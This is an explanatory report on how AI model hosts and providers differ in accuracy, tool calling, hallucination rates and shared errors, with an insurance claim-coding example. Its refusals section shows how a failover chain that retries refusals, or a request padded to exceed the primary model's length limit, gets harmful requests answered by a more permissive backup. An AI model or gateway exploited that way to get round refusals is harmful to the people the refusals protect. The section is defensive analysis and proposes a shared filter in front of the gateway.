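The Chinese developer Moonshot AI tests hosts of its open-weight Kimi K2 models by sending them its own set of prompts and comparing the resulting tool calls with those from its API, according to EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* reports that in November 2025, Moonshot's API made 1,958 tool calls and the host Fireworks made 1,703, or 13% fewer. Random variation is probably not the main reason, since a second version of the model on Moonshot's API made 1,984. All of Fireworks' calls had a valid structure, so a format check would have found nothing wrong.

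If the insurer's model skips the call to look up a policy, it may make up the terms. But the count alone doesn't prove that Fireworks was wrong, because the test treats Moonshot's API as the standard, and that API may sometimes call a tool unnecessarily.

Moonshot AI later tested a range of hosts and reported in *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* that the gap between its own API and theirs was "widespread". Moonshot competes with these hosts for customers, so it benefits if people distrust them. Artificial Analysis, which tests AI models and hosts, provides an outside check. Its *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1* (2026) scores 103 endpoints serving six open-weight models on tool calling, scientific reasoning and recall from long documents. Twenty-four endpoints, or 23%, scored statistically below a copy of the same model that Artificial Analysis ran itself.

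This is better evidence of harm than the 2024 result because it measures accuracy instead of difference. It doesn't rule out smaller losses at the other 79 endpoints. The margin of error averaged 4.3 points for the endpoints that Artificial Analysis scored under both this version of the index and the previous one.

Suppose the insurer's backup host is four points less accurate than its primary. The backup would add about 200 errors if it coded only the 5,000 claims in a million that arrive during outages, but 40,000 if it coded all million. A less accurate host could end up coding every claim even without an outage, because OpenRouter favors cheaper hosts by default, and some hosts are cheap because they have given up accuracy to cut costs. A customer who cares about accuracy should therefore choose the hosts rather than let OpenRouter choose them by price.

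These audits cover only open-weight models. A developer that keeps its weights private decides who may host them, so an insurer that buys Claude from Anthropic, Amazon or Google has less reason to worry. Unofficial resellers don't offer the same assurance. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the test from Gao and colleagues to resellers of well-known models. At one reseller, the answers sold as GPT-5 and GPT-4o mini differed statistically from OpenAI's on both mathematics and science questions.

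### Why hosts of the same model differ

Some hosts round the model's internal numbers more coarsely than others, for example to 8 or 4 bits instead of 16. Rounding slightly shifts the probability of each possible next token. If C is by far the most likely code for a claim, the shift makes no difference, but if C and D are nearly tied, it can change which code the model gives. *compar:IA* (2026), a French government website where people compare models, warns that some of the hosts it uses may serve rounded versions without saying so.

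Rounding a model's numbers to lower precision often does little damage. *KBF* (2026) compared answers to test questions from five hosts that ran GLM-4.7 with 8-bit or 4-bit numbers against those from a full-precision version, and did the same for four hosts of DeepSeek-V3.2. Rounding changed the error rates only slightly. One DeepSeek host, Novita, stood out, but its declared 8-bit precision didn't explain why. A customer who picks hosts by their stated precision could therefore miss a real problem.

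The chat template is another source of differences. A language model receives a conversation as one long text, and the template marks where each message begins and who wrote it. The developer trains the model on a particular template, so a host that uses another gives it text in an unfamiliar form. *DiFR* (2025) sent 2,000 prompts to each of five hosts of Llama 3.1 8B, with randomness turned off, and found that the hosts varied substantially in how closely they matched a reference copy of the model. It cautions that a poor match can result from heavy rounding or just a harmless difference in the template.

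Templates matter especially for tool calls. The model writes a call as text, and the host has to recognize it and convert it into the structured form that the application expects. If the host doesn't recognize the call, the application may receive a stray piece of code instead and never look up the policy. vLLM is a popular program for running models, and its article *Chasing 100% Accuracy* advises using copies of Kimi K2 with updated chat templates. A host that downloaded Kimi K2 early could still be using the old templates.

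Wrong settings explained many of the poor scores that users of Moonshot's models reported. Moonshot's own API now enforces the right values for the settings that control randomness, and the company's test checks whether other hosts do the same.

Hosts also limit requests differently. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) studied open-weight models on a Chinese service that lists 29 providers. It found that providers of the same model differed in how much text it could accept, which features worked and which error codes they returned. A backup host that accepts less text might reject the insurer's longest claims, which tend to be the most complicated. The study did not measure answer quality.

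### Prompts written for another model

If the backup is a different developer's model, the weights change as well as the host. A gateway can translate a request into the backup's format, but it normally doesn't change the wording of the instructions, which the insurer may have spent months adjusting until its primary model coded claims well.

Several studies have tested prompts tuned for one model on other models. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), researchers used software to tune prompts for solving chess puzzles, then gave each model's prompt unchanged to other models. Of 49 such pairings, 31 improved, 16 got worse and two stayed the same. The prompt that helped its own model most was a prompt tuned for Flash Lite, and it made five other models worse. Another prompt improved all seven other models that received it.

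A prompt tuned for the main model can work better on the backup than an untuned prompt, but still worse than one tuned for the backup. *No Loss, No Gain* (2025) reports this pattern for prompts tuned on DeepSeek-V3 for five reasoning tasks. The tuned prompts usually helped Llama 3.3 and GPT-4.1 too, but less than they helped DeepSeek, and in a few cases they did worse than the original, untuned prompts.

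It is hard to predict which prompts will work well on another model. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) shortened prompts as far as each model allowed and then tried them on other models. Prompts shortened on Gemma 2 9B, a small model, averaged 96.7% across five other models for following the original constraints. Prompts shortened on a Qwen model eight times as large transferred less well. The models in this study are old, but it is probably still true that a prompt that works on a large, capable primary model may not work on the backup.

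The average effect on accuracy can be small even when many answers change. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) describes a test with 400 questions about whether one statement follows from another. Giving a model instructions tuned for a different model lowered its accuracy by 1.4 percentage points on average, or five or six questions, but changed about 9.6% of its answers, or 38. Most of the changes must have offset each other or replaced one wrong answer with another.

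If the insurer's claims followed the same pattern, the wrong instructions would change 480 of the 5,000 codes its backup assigns per million claims but add only about 70 errors. A report could accurately show that the error rate had barely changed, even though hundreds of customers had received a different result because of the day they filed.

### Guessing when the answer is unknown

Models from different developers also differ in how often they give a wrong answer when they can't give a correct one. Artificial Analysis tests this with factual questions in fields such as law, health and business. Its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as wrong answers divided by all responses that are not correct, including partial answers and refusals. A model that never declines to answer has a rate near 100%, and one that declines every question it can't answer correctly has a rate of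 zero.

The leading models differ enormously. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at its maximum effort setting. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort. For every 100 questions that a model fails to answer correctly, these rates mean:

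| Model | Wrong answers | Partial answers or none |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59 | 41 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50 | 50 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11 | 89 |

Switching to the backup can change how many wrong answers users get, even on questions that neither model can answer correctly. On 100 such questions, if each model guesses at its usual rate, switching from Gemini 4 Carbon to GPT-6.2 Astra raises the number of wrong answers from 11 to 59. Switching in the other direction lowers it to 11 and leaves 48 more questions without a full answer. Switching from Claude Opus 5.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra adds nine wrong answers.

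In practice, the backup will correctly answer some questions that the primary can't. If Astra could correctly answer 20 of the 100 questions that Carbon couldn't, it would give wrong answers to 59% of the other 80, or about 47. That is still more than four times as many wrong answers as Carbon would give, though users would also get 20 correct ones.

Carbon answers 58% of the test questions correctly and gives wrong answers to 11% of the rest, or about 5% of all questions. For Opus 5.5, the wrong-answer rate on questions it doesn't get right is 50%. Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, which is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Opus has a net score of 48, which together with its 50% rate implies that it answers about 65% of all questions correctly and 17% wrongly. A customer who switched from Carbon to Opus would get about seven more correct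 answers per 100 questions and about a dozen more wrong ones.

Users would find this hard to notice. Excluding partial answers, about 7% of Carbon's answers are wrong, compared with 21% of Opus's. People who have learned over months of use that Carbon is usually right would trust Opus too much during an outage. The test uses difficult questions, so both percentages are probably much lower in everyday use, but users could still expect Opus to be more accurate than it is.

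A gateway that drops or changes the effort setting can also make the same model guess more often. Carbon's rate is 4% at medium effort and 11% at high effort. The rate can differ between versions of a model too, from 50% for GPT-6 Astra to 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

The insurer's four codes don't include one for "unsure", so its models have to guess. The insurer could add a fifth code that sends a claim to staff. If the rates above applied to claims, Carbon would send staff up to 89 of every 100 claims it couldn't code correctly, and Astra up to 41. Switching from Astra to Carbon during an outage could double the work for staff. Switching from Carbon to Astra would reduce their work, but customers would get more wrong codes.

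### Refusals and harmful answers

An accurate answer can still be harmful. If someone asks the insurer's chat assistant how to stage a convincing burglary, the model should refuse. Developers set different rules about what their models should refuse, and during an outage the backup's rules apply. Even the same open-weight model can refuse different requests on different hosts because, as Li and colleagues note, hosts add their own safety filters.

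Suppose the primary refuses 95% of requests like the one about the burglary, and the backup refuses 80%. Of 10,000 such requests, the primary would answer 500 if it were always up. If it is up 99.5% of the time, with ordinary failover, the backup receives 50 requests and answers 10. The total rises only to about 508.

Many more harmful requests get answered if the gateway also treats a refusal as a failure and passes the request on. Some gateways can do this, at least for refusals that arrive as errors. The backup then receives the 9,500 requests that the primary refused. On its own, the backup would have answered 2,000 of the 10,000. Together, the two models answer between 2,000 and 2,500, depending on how many of the 500 requests the primary answers the backup would also have answered. That is at least four times as many as the primary answers alone.

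However many models it contains, such a chain refuses a request only if every model refuses it, so the chain is at least as permissive as its most permissive model. It answers more harmful requests when the models differ in which requests they refuse. If the two models' refusals were independent, the chain would answer 2,400 harmful requests, compared with 2,000 if the models tended to refuse the same ones.

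Still, a good reason to retry refusals is that models also refuse harmless requests. A claim that describes an arson or a stabbing might trigger a safety filter, and a crime victim should not have to wait because of it. Passing refused requests to the backup seems reasonable for claim coding, since the only possible outputs are four letters. The chat assistant can write anything, so the insurer would do better to show the refusal or pass the conversation to a person.

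Users could also reach the more permissive model on purpose. If a gateway switches models when a request is too long for the primary, someone could pad a harmful request until the primary rejected it for its length. To prevent this, the insurer could apply its own filter to every request before the gateway chooses a model. The same rules would then apply whichever model answered, although the models would still differ in what they refuse.

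### Testing a backup and keeping it ready

A customer can avoid many of these surprises by preparing the backup, starting with its prompt. *compar:IA* reports that one of its models, Chocolatine, needed its own instructions to perform about as well as the others. The insurer could write a separate prompt for its backup, run both models on the same 1,000 past claims, and adjust that prompt until the backup's error rate was acceptable. With 1,000 claims and an error rate of 10%, the margin of error is about 1.9 percentage points.

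The insurer should compare how often each model returns each code, not just overall error rates, because two models with the same error rate can make opposite mistakes. One may send honest customers to the fraud investigators, while the other pays claims it should have questioned. If the primary pays 60% of claims at once and the backup pays 66%, the backup will immediately pay about 300 more of the 5,000 claims that arrive during outages than the primary would have. The insurer should also test tool calls and refusals separately.

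Past claims don't reveal an expired key or a recent change at the provider. The insurer could find these problems by continuously sending 1% of its live claims to the backup. At 10,000 claims a day, that is 100 a day, enough to discover a broken connection within the hour. It is also twice the share that goes to the backup because of outages, so this check makes sense only if the backup is about as good as the primary.

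The tests cost little to run. If the two providers release six new versions a year between them and the insurer tests each on 1,000 claims, that adds 6,000 requests a year to about 3.65 million. Staff time costs more. If an expert can code 20 claims an hour, a fresh set of 1,000 takes 50 hours. The insurer also has to rewrite and retest two prompts instead of one whenever it changes the meaning of a code. Li and colleagues found that customers keep using older models after newer ones appear, and suggest that one reason is the work customers have already put into tuning and testing.

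A backup that runs the same model on another host needs less of this work, since the same prompt should work there. Detecting a difference between hosts can also be very cheap. Each audit by Gao and colleagues cost less than a dollar. Finding out whether a difference is harmful takes much more computing. Moonshot's full set of tests takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each, partly because some faults appear only in long answers.

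For some tasks, it's better to queue the work until the primary provider recovers than to send it to a backup. If an outage lasts 14 minutes, the insurer can hold its claims and have the primary code them afterwards, probably without any customer noticing. It could send urgent claims, such as those for burst pipes, to the backup at once, and the rest if the outage lasts an hour. A chat assistant can't make its users wait like this, so it needs a well-tested backup more than the claims software does.

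The insurer should also judge the backup against the correct codes, not the primary's. Comparing a host's answers with those from the developer's API makes sense when both run the same model, but such a comparison can mislead when the models differ. Suppose the primary miscodes 100 of the 1,000 test claims. Backup X repeats 90 of those mistakes, corrects 10 and makes 10 new ones. Backup Y repeats 40, corrects 60 and makes 40 new ones. X agrees with the primary on 98% of claims and Y on only 90%, so a test of agreement would favor X, even though Y's error rate is 8% and X's is 10%.

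## How often models from different companies make the same mistake

One of the insurer's hypothetical backups repeated 90 of the primary's 100 mistakes, and the other repeated 40. Real models from different companies probably repeat closer to 40. Results from one large set of exam questions imply that a typical model repeats about 34 of every 100 mistakes that another company's model makes. For more accurate models, the figure is about 45.

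### Why plain agreement misleads

How often two models give the same answer depends mostly on how accurate they are. Suppose both of the insurer's models code 90% of claims correctly and their mistakes are independent. They are then both right on 81% of claims and give the same wrong code on another 0.3%, so they agree on more than four claims in five. Two models that are right only half the time would agree on about one claim in three.

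Error agreement avoids this problem because it includes only the claims that both models get wrong. It is the share of those claims on which the two models chose the same code. The insurer has four codes, so each claim has three wrong ones, and models that chose among them at random would have an error agreement of 1/3.

Error agreement can also be misleading, because it doesn't show how often both models are wrong. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) measures that separately as joint failure, *J*. Of the questions that at least one of two models gets wrong, *J* is the share that both get wrong. Multiplying *J* by error agreement, *E*, gives the share of those questions on which both models give the same wrong answer.

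The insurer's two backups show why both quantities matter. Both have an error agreement of 100%, because whenever either was wrong together with the primary, it gave the same wrong code. But joint failure is 82% for the backup that repeats 90 mistakes and 29% for the one that repeats 40.

### Error agreement on two leaderboards

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often models made the same mistakes on two public leaderboards. Both use questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam covering subjects from law to astronomy. Stanford's Helm leaderboard included models from 15 companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The other belongs to Hugging Face, a website where developers share open-weight models.

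| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Mean error agreement | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 0.42 | 0.13 |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 0.60 | 0.33 |

The rates expected from random choice differ because most Hugging Face questions have ten options, while Helm's have four, the same number as the insurer's codes. Every pair of models on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on Helm agreed more often than they would have by choosing at random.

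Kim and colleagues then used regression to estimate how much each feature of a pair of models changes error agreement when the other features stay the same. The last row below adds up the regression's accuracy terms for a pair whose models are both one standard deviation more accurate than average.

| Feature of the pair | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Same company | +0.066 | +0.022 |
| Same base architecture | +0.076 | Not available |
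| Both models more accurate | +0.050 | +0.136 |

When two models are both wrong, they are only slightly less likely to give the same wrong answer if they come from different companies. On Helm, two models of average accuracy agree on 62% of the questions they both get wrong if they come from the same company, and on 60% if they don't. Random choice would give 33%, so changing company removes only about 7% of the agreement above chance. On Hugging Face, it removes about 20%.

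Accuracy matters much more on Helm. Two models that are both one standard deviation above average have an error agreement of about 0.74, even if they come from different companies. A customer who chooses the two best models is therefore likely to get two that tend to make the same mistakes.

Models from different companies sometimes make almost all the same mistakes. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the two models were related, so a customer going by the companies' names would have had little reason to expect this.

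The paper's appendix also makes it possible to estimate how many mistakes a backup would repeat. When at least one of two average Helm models from different companies was wrong, both gave the same wrong answer about 24% of the time. Dividing 0.24 by the error agreement of 0.60 gives a joint failure of about 0.40. If the models have equal error rates, the share of one model's mistakes on which the other is also wrong is:

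2*J* / (1 + *J*)

That comes to 57%. The same calculation for the more accurate pair gives 61%. For every 100 mistakes by the primary, the backup would then do the following:

| Backup's answer | Average accuracy | Both more accurate |
|---|---|---|
| The same wrong answer | 34 | 45 |
| A different wrong answer | 23 | 16 |
| The right answer | 43 | 39 |

If the errors were independent, a backup that missed 30% of questions would repeat only 10 of the 100 mistakes, and one that missed 10% would repeat about three. These are rough estimates from averages, and claims may differ from exam questions. But the estimates suggest that a second company's model is far from independent of the first, and also far from a copy of it.

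### Résumé screening

Kim and colleagues also asked 20 models from Meta, Mistral, Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI to rate how well 60 résumés fit 30 jobs, 1,800 pairings in all. The researchers rated 450 of these themselves and subtracted their rating from each model's. For two typical models from different companies, these differences had a correlation of about 0.65, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Coming from the same company raised the correlation by 0.021, too little to distinguish from chance.

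The human ratings probably account for part of that correlation. If a person rates a résumé too low, every model's rating looks too high. If the person's errors vary as much as each model's own, this alone would produce a correlation of 0.5 between the measured errors of models whose actual errors are independent.

The researchers' hiring simulation avoids this problem because it compares the models only with one another. Each employer interviews the quarter of applicants that its model ranks highest. If 20 employers chose at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When the employers used a variety of models, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been poor candidates for every job, but the result shows how shared judgments can lead many companies to reject the same person. A customer whose honest claim is flagged as fraudulent by one insurer's model may also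 be wrongly flagged at another insurer.

### Similarity rises with accuracy

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a different measure and also found that more accurate models err more alike. They compare how often two models agree, *c*, with how often they would agree if their errors were independent, *c*₀. Their measure of similarity is:

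(*c* − *c*₀) / (1 − *c*₀)

A score of 0 means that the models agree no more than independent models with the same accuracies, and 1 means that they always agree. For accuracies *a*₁ and *a*₂ and questions with *k* options, the expected agreement is:

*c*₀ = *a*₁*a*₂ + (1 − *a*₁)(1 − *a*₂) / (*k* − 1)

The insurer's first backup agrees with the primary on 98% of claims, and the second agrees on 90%. Their similarity scores differ much more, at 0.89 and 0.41.

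The full measure also uses the probability each model gives to each option. If two models both give C and D about 50% each, they count as agreeing about half the time, even if C is slightly ahead for one model and D for the other. Comparing only their top choices would count this as complete disagreement.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Models in the more accurate groups were more similar to each other on both question sets, MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard. This supports the finding by Kim and colleagues, but both studies took many of their answers from the same leaderboard, so its flaws could affect both results.

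### Tests of newer models

The models in both studies are now old. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 15 newer ones, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Chen measured error correlation, which is 0 if one model's errors give no information about the other's and 1 if both are wrong on exactly the same questions. This measure doesn't show whether two models gave the same wrong answer. On a mixture of tests, the average correlation was 0.53 for models from the same family and 0.46 for models from different families. On MMLU-Pro, the averages were 0.40 and 0.38. Using models from different companies still seems to make only a small difference.

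Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why even a clear fall in correlation may not help much. If two models have error rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ and error correlation *ρ*, both are wrong on this share of questions:

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

One study tested whether 15 open-weight models would accept false statements, using simple classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the average error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. For two models with the insurer's 10% error rate, that would reduce the share of claims both get wrong from 4.2% to 3.3%. If their errors were independent, the share would be 1%.

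In the experiment, both models in a pair accepted 9.8% of false claims when the models came from the same family and 8.9% when they came from different families. With a second type of classifier, the rate was 8.4% for same-family pairs and 8.9% for different-family pairs. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so the choice of pair mattered far more than whether the models came from different families.

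*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models and reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. This figure may not be comparable with Helm's 60%, because agreement can be measured in different ways. For example, if three of four failing models choose option B, 75% of them chose the most common wrong answer, but only half of the possible pairs agree.

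Models can also be confident when they make the same mistake. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with Claude models on 46 questions from GPQA, a graduate-level science test. All four models missed six of the questions, and GPT-4.1 and Claude were usually confident when they shared a wrong answer. The sample is too small to give a reliable rate, but it suggests that the insurer would miss some shared errors if it checked only the claims on which the models seem unsure.

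*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 on 568 questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among people. These figures are weaker evidence of shared mistakes than they look. If an event with a 30% chance happens, every forecaster who correctly said 30% has the same error, so two perfect forecasters would have an error correlation of 1. The human figures also come from earlier research, which may have used different questions.

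### Independently written programs

Design diversity, or using separately built versions of a program, protects fully against design flaws only if the versions fail independently. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) describes a 1986 test of this by John Knight and Nancy Leveson. Working separately from the same specification, 27 programmers at two universities each wrote a program to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. Across a million test cases, the programs failed together significantly more often than independent programs would have.

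Ron and colleagues repeated the experiment with AI coding agents, using the original specification. They made 69 attempts with various combinations of agent, programming language and model, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Forty-eight programs passed the initial tests. In another million test cases, two or more of these programs failed on the same case 429 times, while independent failures would have produced about 115 such cases. Some programs written by different agents in different languages failed on the same cases. Many of the shared failures came from parts of the specification that were especially difficult or ambiguous.

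*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) compares programs that twelve models wrote for 224 programming problems. Programs from different models looked less alike than programs from the same model, and their failures overlapped less, but still far more than they would by chance. Combining three programs by majority vote achieved only 43% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. Even programs that failed different tests often contained the same underlying fault.

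### Similar answers to open-ended requests

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 70 models on 100 open-ended requests, which have no single right answer, and collected 50 responses to each request from every model. Software that converts a text's meaning into numbers was used to score how similar the responses were. Average similarity between pairs of different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, while responses to unrelated requests usually scored 0.1 to 0.2. When asked to describe a line of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both produced phrases such as "Elevate your iPhone with our".

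The comparison with unrelated requests exaggerates the effect. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzed many of the original responses. Pairs of responses to the same request had a median similarity of about 0.7 even when they expressed different ideas, because they shared a topic and format. Some convergence remained, since same-request pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as these different-idea pairs.

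Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for metaphors about time, and 80.5% of the responses compared time to a river. But people have used that metaphor since ancient Greece, and neither study measured how varied human responses would be.

Similar prose also isn't good evidence of shared mistakes. Tieman and Markou tested 38 models from 20 providers on open-ended requests and questions with known answers. After they adjusted for accuracy, pairs whose open-ended answers differed more in meaning shared about as many wrong answers as other pairs, or slightly fewer, depending on how they measured meaning. For the insurer, similar prose may be an advantage, because customers would notice less change when the backup writes their letters.

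### Why models make the same mistakes

Models can get the same questions wrong just because some questions are harder than others. Suppose half of the insurer's claims are easy and neither model miscodes them, while each model miscodes 20% of the rest. Each model then has an overall error rate of 10%. If their errors on the hard claims are independent, both models are wrong on 2% of all claims, twice the 1% expected if their errors were independent across all claims.

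When two models choose the same wrong code for an insurance claim, the claim's difficulty alone doesn't explain the match. One wrong code must also seem more plausible than the others. Exam writers often include options that match a common misunderstanding, and a claim can mislead in a similar way. If a policyholder describes old wear on a roof as storm damage, two models may both accept the description even if they weren't trained on any of the same texts.

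Overlapping training data could make models from different companies more likely to make the same mistakes. Developers train models on large amounts of public text, so a widely copied error could reach many models. Developers may also train models on other models' output, either deliberately or because it has spread across the web. Jiang and colleagues suggest shared data sources and AI-generated training text as possible reasons for similar responses, but they didn't test either explanation, and most developers keep their training data secret.

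Similar tuning may contribute too. After a model learns from a large body of text, developers usually train it further to follow instructions and give answers that people like. Goel and colleagues found that the link between accuracy and similarity was stronger in models trained this way. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, which suggests that difficulty isn't the main reason for the trend. Their early results also suggest that a different architecture may not be enough to make models err differently.

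These findings are correlations. A better test would train several models that were identical except for one factor, such as their data, and count their shared mistakes. But none of the likely causes is confined to one company, so it isn't surprising that switching companies reduces shared mistakes so little.

### Could wrong answer keys explain the results?

A test's answer key may also contain errors. If two models both give the right answer to a question whose key is wrong, the test counts this as a shared mistake. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found wrong keys in several tests, including MMLU-Pro, and some questions with no single best answer. Some errors had spread because researchers built new tests from old ones.

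Wrong keys could even create the appearance that better models err more alike. Imagine a test with four options per question and the wrong answer in the key for 4% of questions. Two models take it, and their real mistakes are independent and random. The test would report the following:

| Each model's real error rate | Reported error agreement |
|---|---|
| 30% | 41% |
| 20% | 53% |
| 10% | 76% |
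| 5% | 90% |

As models improve, they make fewer real mistakes, but the errors in the answer keys remain, so those errors account for a growing share of the apparent mistakes.

This objection is serious for the most accurate models. If two models each miss 10% of questions and their error agreement is 0.74, the estimate for accurate Helm models, wrong answer keys on about 4% of questions could account for all their agreement above chance. For average models that each miss 30%, about 12% of the keys would have to be wrong. The audit doesn't give an error rate for MMLU as a whole, but 12% would be very high.

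Other flaws are much more common. *BenchMarker* (2026) found at least two writing flaws in 44% of the questions in AQUA, a multiple-choice test, and these questions were harder for models. But a badly worded question can still have a correct answer key.

Automatic grading errors, like a wrong answer key, can make models appear to share mistakes. In a larger test by Chen, all 67 models missed 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems. Some of these may be real shared failures, but a grader that rejects correct answers in an unexpected form would produce the same result. Chen regraded all the answers after finding that an earlier grader had lowered one model's accuracy by 26 percentage points.

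Gorbett and colleagues found a way to detect some shared mistakes without an answer key. They showed models pairs of opposite claims, such as that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. If two models each accept both claims, they share a mistake, because both can't be true. Up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, and these contradictions alone were enough to prove at least 11% false. Some shared mistakes are therefore real, although errors in answer keys probably exaggerate how often the best models make them.

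The insurer's own records can also contain wrong codes. If both models return C for 20 past claims that staff coded D, an expert should review those claims. The staff may have made a mistake, or the definitions of C and D may be unclear. Unclear definitions would continue to cause errors in both models, and rewriting them would help more than changing providers.

### Tasks on which different models succeed

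Models also correctly answer many of the questions that other models get wrong, as the 43 right answers in the Helm estimate suggest. The Colombian law test is weaker evidence of this than it appears. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, but if each question had four options, 15 models guessing at random would produce at least one right answer on 98.7% of questions.

Chen's results show how much the question format matters. On each of 130 multiple-choice questions from GPQA, at least one of 52 models was right, while the best single model scored 84.6%. Chen also removed the options from 79 GPQA questions and asked models to write their own answers. On 10 of them, every model was wrong. The insurer's four codes are a multiple-choice format, so its models will sometimes disagree just because one of them guessed correctly.

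Programming problems give better evidence because a program is very unlikely to pass a thorough set of tests by luck. Chen gave 18 models 63 difficult problems. The best model solved 52, and the other 17 between them solved six of the 11 it missed. The models clearly had some different strengths, but an insurer with only one backup model could expect it to solve fewer than six of those 11.

Customers may find a more useful backup by comparing how models write. Tieman and Markou compressed pairs of responses with software like that used to make zip files. Two responses that compress much better together than separately share patterns of wording and structure. After adjusting for length, mix of characters, meaning and accuracy, they found that models with fewer shared patterns also shared fewer wrong answers on all ten tests.

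When Tieman and Markou used this measure to choose groups of five models, all five were wrong on about 0.4 fewer questions per 100 than in equally accurate groups. They suggest that the effect is small partly because current models are not very diverse.

The insurer can measure overlap more directly by running each candidate on the 1,000 past claims it already uses for testing. The primary model miscodes about 100 of them. If a candidate repeats 34 of those mistakes, the margin of error is about nine percentage points. The test could then distinguish that candidate from one that repeats 60, but not reliably from one that repeats 40.

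## Using several models to catch errors

A second company's model repeats perhaps 34 to 45 of every 100 mistakes that the first one makes. The insurer could catch some of the rest by comparing two models' codes, letting three models vote, or having one model review another's code.

### A cross-check between two models

In a cross-check, the insurer's software sends each claim to two models without giving either one the other's answer. If both return the same code, the software acts on it. If the codes differ, the software puts the claim in a queue for a member of staff to decide.

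A wrong code gets through only if both models are wrong and both choose the same wrong code:

undetected errors = P(both wrong) × error agreement

Suppose two models each miscode 10% of claims. If their errors are independent and random, both are wrong on 1% of claims and match on a third of those, so 0.33% of claims get an undetected wrong code. A more realistic guess is that both are wrong on 6% of claims and give the same wrong code on 60% of those, which is close to the averages on the Helm leaderboard. Then 3.6% of claims get an undetected wrong code.

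| Per 10,000 claims | One model | Cross-check, independent errors | Cross-check, correlated errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right code, no review | 9,000 | 8,100 | 8,600 |
| Wrong code, no review | 1,000 | 33 | 360 |
| Claims for staff | 0 | 1,867 | 1,040 |

Even with correlated errors, the cross-check stops 640 of the primary's 1,000 wrong codes. It requires paying a second model's fee for every claim and having staff review the claims on which the models disagree. At 10,000 claims a day and 20 reviews an hour, the 1,040 disputed claims take 52 hours a day, the work of six or seven people. The time is well spent, because the primary was wrong in 640 of those claims, while a random sample of the same size would contain only 104 of its mistakes. In 240 of the disputes neither model is right, so staff should code the claim themselves instead of choosing between the two codes.

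A low rate of disagreement can be bad news. The correlated models give staff less to do than the independent ones because they miss more errors together. The insurer can work out how bad things might be. Every dispute involves at least one wrong code, and every undetected error involves two. If the models' average error rate is *e* and they disagree on a fraction *D* of claims, undetected errors are therefore at most:

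*e* − *D*/2

For the correlated models, that is 10% − 5.2%, or 4.8%. The true figure is 3.6%.

A sudden rise in disagreement can also reveal a fault at one provider, without any test claims. In the worst hour of Anthropic's August 2025 routing fault, disagreement would have risen from about 10% to 16% if half of the misrouted answers had been wrong. The insurer handles about 417 claims an hour, so chance moves the hourly figure by only about 1.5 points, and the rise would have been noticeable. This check could work even with the same model on two hosts.

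### Cross-checks in practice

*A comparative benchmark of DeepSeek-R1 on the USMLE* gives a small example with older models. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1 pro answered 321 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam and agreed on 257. Both were wrong on 13 of those, or 4% of the whole set, which is close to the 3.6% in the insurer's example. The other 64 questions, one in five, would have gone to a person. When the models agreed, they were right 94.9% of the time, which was not significantly better than DeepSeek-R1's score on all the questions. Many of the disagreements came from o1 pro's mistakes. When one model is clearly better than the other, staff reviewing the disagreements spend much of their time confirming that the better model was right.

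Requiring more models to agree catches more errors but leaves more cases for people to check. Courvoisier, Buitrago-Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond human gold standards*, used small open-weight models to decide whether each of 1,020 medical trials had tested a drug. When at least two of three models had to agree, they classified 99.8% of the trials, and 92.9% of those classifications were correct. When all three had to agree, they classified 76.1%, and 98.2% were correct. Per 1,000 trials, the stricter rule cut wrong classifications from about 71 to 14 but left 239 trials for people to classify.

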